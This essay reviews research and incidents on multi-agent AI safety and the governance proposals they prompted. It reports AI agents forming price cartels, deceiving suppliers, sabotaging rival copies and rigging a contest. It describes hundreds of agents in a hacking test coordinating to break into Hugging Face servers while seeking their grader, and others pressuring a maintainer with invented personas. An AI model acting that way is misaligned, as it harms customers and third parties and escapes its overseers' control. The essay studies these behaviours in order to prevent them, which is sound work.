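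The pricing games leave out most of what a business does. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

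*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but each used a human name. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately charged $2.14.

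Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report what Sol had done. When Opus also cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never acted.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did the same. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gave a partial explanation. Anthropic had found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left this training out of Opus 4.8.

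Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. It still fixed prices, though less often, and threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreement. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so more to avoid punishment than because collusion was wrong. Anderson's claim that the lying, threats and cartels disappeared is therefore too strong.

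The improvement also didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

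In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it deceived suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices.

This history suggests that training strongly affects how agents treat competitors. The exact contribution of the business training is unclear because successive models differ in many other ways. A clean test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in whether they received that training.

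Removing the training also reduced earnings. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished the single-player year with about $3,000, compared with $10,900 for Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would choose Opus 4.7, the less honest model, which is the kind of selection pressure Hendrycks expects. But honesty doesn't have to cost this much. GPT-6 Astra made more than any other model, about $15,500, and Andon Labs never found it lying.

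### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a Claude model to each rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine all three could access, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each instruction was harmless on its own, but no two copies could both succeed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

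Every model quickly concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own programs and tried to shut their rivals out, using increasingly aggressive methods. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked out the others, while others ended when all but one gave up or when every agent accepted a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

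In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed the harmful programs they had installed, and asked a person to step in.

With better models, the outcome changed from constant fighting to 98% truces, but that figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. That did no harm in a laboratory, but a hospital that lost access to its records for an hour could not undo the damage so easily. More capable models can also take forceful action faster. Anthropic therefore doesn't think that the ability to settle conflicts simply improves with capability.

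The truces were not always what an owner would want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to decide which language the program would use. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. After losing, the other two agents abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The contest solved the problem of cooperation by ending the fighting, but it created a problem of control, because two users lost a decision in a competition they knew nothing about, on terms the winner had helped to choose. It would have been better, though slower, for the agents to ask a person.

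All three agents in each run were also copies of the same model. Copies may find it easier to guess one another's motives, so these results can't show whether Mythos 5 would make peace as often with a model from another company.

### Why better models may not be enough

Other tests had similarly mixed results. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the older models coordinated very badly. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got a high share of its changes accepted while also doing real work on shared files. It was the newest of these models, though Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models on many other tasks.

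Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from individual alignment. It sees no sign that the failures are permanent or that they will fix themselves. The evidence fits this view better than steady progress. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models on hidden information and almost always reached a truce, but price fixing fell with Opus 4.8, came back with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and vanished with Opus 5.5.

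Developers also can't solve the problem just by training agents to cooperate. Anderson points out that agents trained to work under another agent may learn to defer to a group even when it is doing something wrong. OpenAI thinks such training played an important part in its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Training agents to resist one another may make them exploit their rivals or keep pursuing their own goals when a person tries to correct them.

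Keeping agents apart would avoid some of these problems, but groups can be useful. In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. About half of the group's finds were in parts of the code that the independent agents weren't told to search. In the parts both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient, but they had only 12 finds in common. Using both methods would therefore find more flaws than using either alone.

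### From a simulated year to the long run

The contradictory-instructions and game-building tests lasted only hours. The Arena covers a year, but that year is simulated and leaves out much that could happen in a real one, such as owners replacing a model that loses money, customers organising, or a new company entering the market. The results show that harmful patterns can start quickly, but not whether they would grow or whether people would stop them.

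Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to keep promises, but they can also keep price-fixing agreements more easily. Their habits could outlast the circumstances that produced them. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without anyone in charge, along with collective biases that the agents didn't show individually. This could be the beginning of path dependence, but it is far from lock-in because people can still replace the agents.

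The stakes are artificial too, and the agents often notice. Opus 4.8 sometimes justified price fixing by saying the simulation allowed it. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 remembered the research paper describing the vending test. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also missed the wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and it finished twelfth.

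More realistic tests may not fully solve this. Anthropic reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks, the model was right 79% of the time. An agent that recognises a test might behave worse because nobody can get hurt, or better because it expects to be graded. Fable 5's reasoning is hard to interpret. It described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement and calling it "market stabilization".

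The Arena may differ most from ordinary life in its lack of enforcement. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, and the Arena's management ignored every complaint. Real companies that fix prices risk large fines, and many competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess. Sol's complaint about Opus could have ended a real cartel, and might also have got Sol into trouble. The Arena is therefore a better guide to unpoliced markets than to markets with an active regulator.

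Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to judge which laboratory results to trust. Researchers would first vary the rules of a simulation, such as who can see whose messages or how much the agents remember, to find out what produces a harmful pattern. They would then check whether the same pattern appears among systems in use. If it doesn't, the simulation may have left out something important, such as a customer who complains to someone with the power to act.

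## Observations of AI systems in real use

In Anthropic's pricing games, AI sellers kept prices high together. This might not last in a real market, where customers can complain and regulators can investigate. Researchers can check this using data from German petrol stations, which have to disclose their prices and for which automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017.

### Petrol stations that match every cut

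No public record shows which petrol stations bought the pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. They tracked four measures: how often each station changed its prices in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how closely its prices followed the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

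Stations that buy such software may also be better run, which could raise their profits anyway. The researchers therefore used differences between brands, because a head office that supports the software makes all its stations more likely to adopt it, regardless of local conditions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account by two of the team, puts the resulting rise in margins at roughly 15%. A station's margin is the pump price minus what the station pays for the fuel.

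Margins rose only at stations with a rival nearby. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. If a station normally made 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

Better demand prediction alone should have helped lone stations too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose two neighbouring stations each earn €10 an hour. If one undercuts the other, it earns €18 an hour until its rival responds, and then both earn €6. If the rival takes five hours to respond, the first station gains an extra €40. If the rival's software responds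 in six minutes, the first station gains only 80 cents and loses that over the next twelve minutes at the lower price, so neither station has much reason to cut its price.

The software can therefore benefit every station owner while drivers pay higher prices. A regulator who examined it at a station without rivals would find nothing wrong. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively, and in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law.

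The researchers couldn't see which pricing software each station used. If neighbours bought from the same supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices directly. In more than 20 lawsuits brought in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States accused RealPage, which sells pricing software for rented housing, of enabling this kind of coordination, but these accusations are not measurements. The German software is older than today's language-model agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

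### The break-in at Hugging Face

The petrol software did roughly what its owners wanted, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent is told about a weakness in a program and has to use it to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone.

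On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages on an internal service that other agents also used, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models independently, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Nearly all ran an unreleased research model.

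The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken about how they would be graded. They had soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed a grader would check their records and reject any code obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find information about this grader on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the code, so they could have submitted it and passed. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, which did not improve their scores.

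Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail. Some agents also used their peers as an excuse. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

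A few agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. But no agent alerted a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so.

### How much the group contributed

The break-in fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion well, since the agents cooperated where people wanted them to work separately. But it can't show that aligned agents become dangerous together, because these agents weren't aligned. They often recognised that they were doing something OpenAI didn't intend. Even Großmann, who argues that alignment doesn't compose, uses it as an example of ordinary misalignment.

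OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating and cheated more often as training went on. Impossible tasks then gave them a reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Single agents had also overstepped before. In May, according to OpenAI, one that was looking for a missing file used someone else's Hugging Face login details, which it had found online.

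Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This makes the participation rate hard to interpret. During the main attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 agents were ready to break the rules from the start, and that 90% of these found the board, compared with 1% of the rest. The board would have 1,090 members, and 83% of them would have been ready to break the rules before reading any messages.

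Missing safeguards also played a part. OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning weren't running during these tests, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate after the fact, and the lack of monitoring better explains why the attack continued than why it began.

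The group still seems to have made things considerably worse. Agents divided up the work and shared discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues think this group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the board to over 90% after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's data and another confirmed that it worked. There is also some evidence of pressure between agents. One agent paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then treated another agent's "GO" message as permission.

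It is unknown how much worse, because Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model themselves and so couldn't test the same agents without a message board. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

The incident is also relevant to whether people correct problems in time, because even a single company with full authority over its agents was slow to understand what they were doing together. The news site Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team had seen an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using such a board, but the staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early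 July, staff rebuilt the service after an outage. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but within days new agents had created another board. OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting. It then isolated the model and put its largest planned training run on hold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. One agent left public offers to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had created.

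AISI had turned off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. Yet some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so this incident is better evidence about individual alignment than about groups.

### Four lessons, with different support

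Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from these incidents and an earlier one. The best supported is that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for espionage by splitting the operation into harmless-looking pieces for separate agents, and its monitoring had failed to catch this. This is good evidence that checks on individual agents can miss what a group is doing, although people had designed this group to cause harm. Anderson is more cautious about whether the Hugging Face agents corrupted one another.

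Agents may also behave badly only in certain situations. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents behaved badly together when they faced similar tasks and read the same messages. Many safety arguments focus on an agent that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere, but these agents apparently had no such goal. Anderson also worries that most of the agents working inside an AI company might suddenly turn against it, though this is conjecture rather than observation. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour from agent to agent is currently easy to limit.

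The claim that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals is mostly conjecture, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed. The reasoning is that agents with big plans need more help, so they recruit more, and that only persistent groups survive attempts to remove them. Agents that were stuck did look for help, but their goal remained only a passing grade.

OpenAI's account suggests that the message board returned because earlier training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so new agents were likely to invent them again. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the group survived removal. The case is a real example of selection pressure, which training applied accidentally to the model rather than to the group.

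Anderson's remaining lesson is that each way of training agents to deal with one another brings its own problems. OpenAI thinks teamwork training contributed to the attack, based on a review of training records, which is reasonable evidence but not a controlled comparison. Anderson also predicts that rewarding agents for their individual share of a group's success, a method companies may adopt, would teach them to hide their work or claim credit for others'.

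### Chatbots and the range of people's ideas

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots and their users form a loop. A chatbot learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. The next version then learns from those users. This could gradually narrow the range of what people think, and the change might go unnoticed.

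In their mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate some quantity. Everyone keeps making their own imperfect measurements and also consults one AI, which bases its answer partly on what everyone believes. People treat the answer as fresh evidence, although some of it is their own opinion coming back to them. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking a belief at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth, however long people go on measuring, if

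(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25. One unit of evidence from one person comes back to the group as a quarter of a unit, then as a sixteenth, and soon fades. With weights of 0.2, the left side is 4. The same evidence comes back as 4 units, then 16, then 64, and people's first impressions soon outweigh anything they measure later.

The threshold is low, since 100 people would need weights only slightly above 0.1 to cross it. But the theorem counts any answer that isn't exactly right as false. If each measurement is typically off by 10, the errors are independent and the weights are 0.2, the group will usually settle within about 1 of the truth, because the AI averages over so many people. The group will still be far too confident in its answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and anything an AI learns from sources other than people,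 could weaken the loop.

The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's opinions. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can make opinions converge, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

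Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They arranged the ideas in users' messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

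The results were mixed. Diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes, though other measures gave unclear results for one of those changes. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a drop after new versions arrived. Only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure wasn't one of them.

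Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. One possibility is that people ask a new version different questions because it is good at different things. What people ask a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone can stop asking about religion without changing their religion.

### Missing comparisons and a short record

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies could provide better evidence through randomised trials. A company could, for example, give half its users a new version six months late and compare the two halves. The petrol study came closest to such a comparison, because some stations had no rivals and some markets had no adopters. An equivalent test for the Hugging Face incident would run the same agents on the same tasks, with and without a way to communicate, in a properly isolated system.

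The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Collecting more wouldn't be enough to tell whether groups of agents go wrong more often than single agents, because researchers would also need to know how many agents of each kind had worked without trouble.

None of these cases is lasting lock-in. A petrol station can switch off its software, although it has little reason to if high margins depend on every station using it. A government could also order all the stations to stop using it. OpenAI shut its agents down. The drop in the diversity of ideas could reverse, and among some users diversity was rising.

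People have used chatbots on a large scale for only about four years. Even if lock-in had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of it not happening in that time would be 66%. If it had happened, observers might not know yet, because finding out whether a change was permanent would take far longer than four years.

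## Proposals for making the whole system safe

OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face by shutting down its own agents. If the agents had belonged to a thousand owners, nobody could have shut them all down, and it might have taken weeks to find out who owned them. Most proposals for system-level safety try to ensure that people can tell who is acting and that someone can stop them.

Two groups of researchers have published detailed plans. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from the possibility that a network of narrower agents, rather than a single system, will be the first to reach AGI, defined as AI that can do any task people routinely do. The agents might do this by passing each job to the one best suited to it, and people might not notice when the network reached AGI. The paper proposes having agents trade inside a controlled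 market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside law. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) adds a specific way of writing and enforcing the rules, which the same group then tested in a simulated market.

### Identity and records

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a cryptographic identity, which others can check but not forge. A central directory would link each identity to the agent's legal owner. If an agent created other agents, their actions would trace back to the same owner. A log would record every agent's actions, and each entry would contain a code computed from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to change every later code too, and comparing the log with other copies would reveal the changes.

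In the ten-firm case, the computing service ended the flood of requests by limiting how many each firm could send. This limit works only if the service knows which agents belong to which firm. Otherwise, a firm limited to one request a second could send thirty by inventing thirty agents.

Records also need readers. OpenAI's staff saw one of the agents' message boards almost eight weeks before the company began shutting the tests down.

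### One rule, from detection to sanction

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues represent a set of rules as a governance graph, which shows an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and has a fixed list of what moves an agent from one to another. The graph is public, and software outside the agents applies it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI-run firms each made the same two products and repeatedly chose how much of each to produce. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that agents in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm nearly abandoning the product its rival makes more cheaply. In that earlier study, a firm's unit cost was 40 for one product and 50 for the other, and the price started at 100 and fell by 1 for every two units on sale. Each firm earns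 about 1,444 a round if they compete and 1,800 if each takes one product for itself, which raises the price customers pay from about 63 to 70.

The rule requires firms to choose their quantities independently. Each round, a simple program that contains no language model checks the public figures for signs such as both firms changing their output in step or one firm dominating a product. If the figures cross a threshold, the program opens a case and the firm gets a public warning, which costs it nothing. If the pattern continues, the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it. The last step removes the firm from the market for a few rounds. A second program applies these penalties. It can take only the steps listed in the graph, and it records each one.

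Under the graph, warnings and suspensions also expire, and a firm with healthier figures for two rounds in a row earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

With the earlier study's numbers, a firm gains about 356 a round from dividing the market, and the lowest fine is 630. That fine is enough to deter the firm if it expects the program to catch it at least 56% of the time. The highest fine, 1,800, would be enough at 20%.

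Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements. With no rules, 50% of the markets ended in the most severe category of collusion. A written ban in the firms' prompts reduced the share only to 44%, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. With the governance graph, the share was 5.6%. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and nine of the 90 markets needed no action.

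These are large effects, but the researchers judged success by much the same figures the program monitored. Firms that learned to keep those figures low might still overcharge their customers. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that customers gained something, though the fines may account for part of the fall.

The program could also punish honest firms. It lets a firm recover only if an index of concentration is at or below 0.65, where 0.5 means that the two firms split a product evenly and 1 means a monopoly. If the weaker firm's unit cost were 60 instead of 50, ordinary competition would give the stronger firm 80% of the sales and raise the index to 0.68, above the limit. Each market would need its own thresholds, updated as costs changed.

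Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue that a graph is much easier to check than the agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might go wrong together, but inspectors need to check the graph only once. Their argument holds when the temptation to break a rule doesn't depend on the size of the group. In the ten-player game, a penalty of more than 2.5 that was certain to be applied would work as well for 1,000 owners as for ten. But someone would still have to watch all 1,000 agents, and a larger group may find ways to do harm that the graph doesn't list.

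### When a written rule is enough

A second simulation had a very different result for written rules. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. The agent earned 10 points if it broke the rules by sending the file to an outside specialist without approval, and 9 if it got approval first. Using a specialist inside the organisation earned between 2 and 10 points.

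Agents sent the file out improperly in 46 of 384 episodes when they had no rules, and in none when they had a detailed written rule. A guard program that checked the file's original restrictions also let no violations through, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes. In 44 of these, the agent then finished the task properly. Another guard checked only the file's current label and let through 22 violations, in which the agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek V3.2, had changed the label before sending the file.

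The written rule may have worked here because the agent gave up little by obeying it. Asking for approval lost the agent one point in ten, whereas firms that stopped dividing the market would have given up about a fifth of their profits. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a likely explanation. Since a single AI agent made all the decisions in each episode, the experiment is better evidence about how to write and enforce rules than about how groups behave.

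Abdullah X also found that publishing a limit can change behaviour in unwanted ways. Four agents shared a computing service that capped each request at 30 units. Agents that needed less than 30 and were trying to maximise everyone's benefit asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases when they didn't know the cap, and in 16 when they did.

The two main proposals differ on this kind of openness. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues want everything in the graph to be public, so that outsiders can check the enforcer. Tomašev and colleagues want the conditions that trigger an intervention to be hidden and to keep changing, as in a financial audit, because clever agents would otherwise stop just short of triggering one. Secrecy makes the rules harder to game, but it also lets an enforcer target its enemies more easily.

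### Fees, brakes and walls

A market can also discourage harm through prices. In the ten-firm case, suppose the slots available each second are worth €1 in total. If each firm sends one request, each gets 10 cents' worth. A firm that sent a second request would raise its share from a tenth to two-elevenths, worth about 8 cents more. A fee of 9 cents a request would make the second request unprofitable, and the service wouldn't need to know who owned which agent. But each firm would then pay 9 cents for 10 cents' worth of slots, so the service would have to return most of the money for the fee to be much of an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest small charges like this on dealings between agents, and acknowledge that they have drawbacks.

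One proposal for stopping cascades is to use circuit breakers like those that pause trading on stock exchanges. If transactions suddenly surged, the breakers would first slow the agents responsible and, if that failed, halt all non-essential activity until people found the cause. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as essential, since an economy that runs on agents couldn't safely stop delivering medicines.

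Owners might also have to put down a deposit before their agents took on risky work, and lose it if the agents misbehaved. This would give owners a reason to prevent misbehavior, since a fine would do little to deter an agent that exists for an hour.

All of this would happen inside a market partly sealed off from the rest of the world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "permeability" for how much such a market and the outside world can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, so Tomašev and colleagues would have people approve important actions before they took effect. But they doubt that people could keep up. If agents made 10,000 requests a day and each took two minutes to check, about 42 reviewers would have to work eight-hour shifts, and some of the agents might be trying to wear the reviewers down.

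### Different models and tests of whole groups

Mixing models from different developers did little to prevent collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on the study's scale from 0 to 4, and pairs of the same model averaged 3.0. Mixed markets were not reliably more competitive in the earlier pricing experiments either.

Variety is more likely to help with oversight, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) warns that several AI supervisors may simply come to agree with one another, and recommends giving them different kinds of evidence and separate powers.

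Testing would have to change as well. A laboratory could run pricing software at two simulated petrol stations on the same street to see how the programs react to each other, which a test at a single station can't show. Red teams are people or AI systems that attack a product to find its weaknesses, and Tomašev and colleagues want them to attack whole groups of agents. The researchers also propose watching for groups that start solving problems none of their members can solve alone.

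Some of this work has begun. *House Rules* introduces an open testbed in which agents play poker, sell one another code and talk in a public chat, while researchers change how the agents are scored or whether buyers can leave reviews. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci and colleagues describe a simulated news feed in which they varied the number of likes on each story independently of its position, to find out which makes agents follow the crowd.

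The enforcement also needs testing. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists punishment cascades among the possible failures. For example, an agent that has paid a fine might be unable to pay its supplier, which then misses its own deadline and is fined too.

### Who enforces the rules

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues think a good enough graph could make agents behave well whatever their private goals. This requires that the agents care about penalties, can't hide what they do and can't attack the enforcer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might not have met any of these conditions. They wanted a passing grade, so a fine would have meant little to them, and they were good at breaking into computers.

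Tomašev and colleagues make a weaker claim. They say each agent in the market must also be individually aligned, and they treat the market's rules as an extra layer of protection.

Enforcement raises the same problem. The detection program in the simulated market needed no judgement because output and market share are numbers. A person or an AI judge would have to decide whether a sales email deceived someone, and there would be far too many emails for people to read. Tomašev and colleagues propose using AI judges to decide whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, and an AI overseer to decide whether an owner should lose a deposit. If the agents being judged could persuade or corrupt these systems, the rules would not protect people. S P and Kumaraguru, in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put AI agents in simulated government posts and scored them for breaking rules and abusing their positions.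 They conclude that developers should establish an agent's integrity before anyone gives it authority.

System-level rules might reduce the number of agents that have to be trustworthy, but not to zero. On a small scale, a team with a safety lead depends heavily on that one agent for its safety.

### Keeping big decisions reversible

These measures deal with everyday harm. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill offers different ideas for preventing lock-in, but warns that many may be misguided or even harmful.

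One proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, unlike an AI-enforced treaty with no end date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". A more recent example is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

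An expiry date changes what happens to a law when people can't agree on it. Suppose passing or repealing a law takes 60 votes out of 100, and only 45 members still support an old law. The other 55 can't repeal it, so it stays in force if it is permanent but lapses if it needs renewal. Good laws could lapse too. For example, a ban on using AI to seize power would end if only 55 members voted to renew it. MacAskill thinks expiry dates make most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights to give AI systems. If AI made the world change much faster, 20 years could be far too long, so a law might instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work.

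MacAskill would also rather wait on space. The Sun gives out roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured a thousandth of that output would have a million times the energy of all the sunlight falling on the planet, and could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves it unclear which private uses of space resources are allowed. MacAskill suggests that future agreements include a clause requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system. Other limits could take effect automatically, for instance once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

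Such clauses might be easy to pass today because hardly anyone expects them to matter soon. For the same reason, agreement now is poor evidence that a country with a large lead would obey them later.

The remaining measures would make it harder to seize power. MacAskill draws on an analysis by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who worry that AI systems could be loyal to a leader personally or have secret loyalties, and that a small group could have sole access to the best AI tools for planning and hacking. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limit what even their own executives can do with it. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee it.

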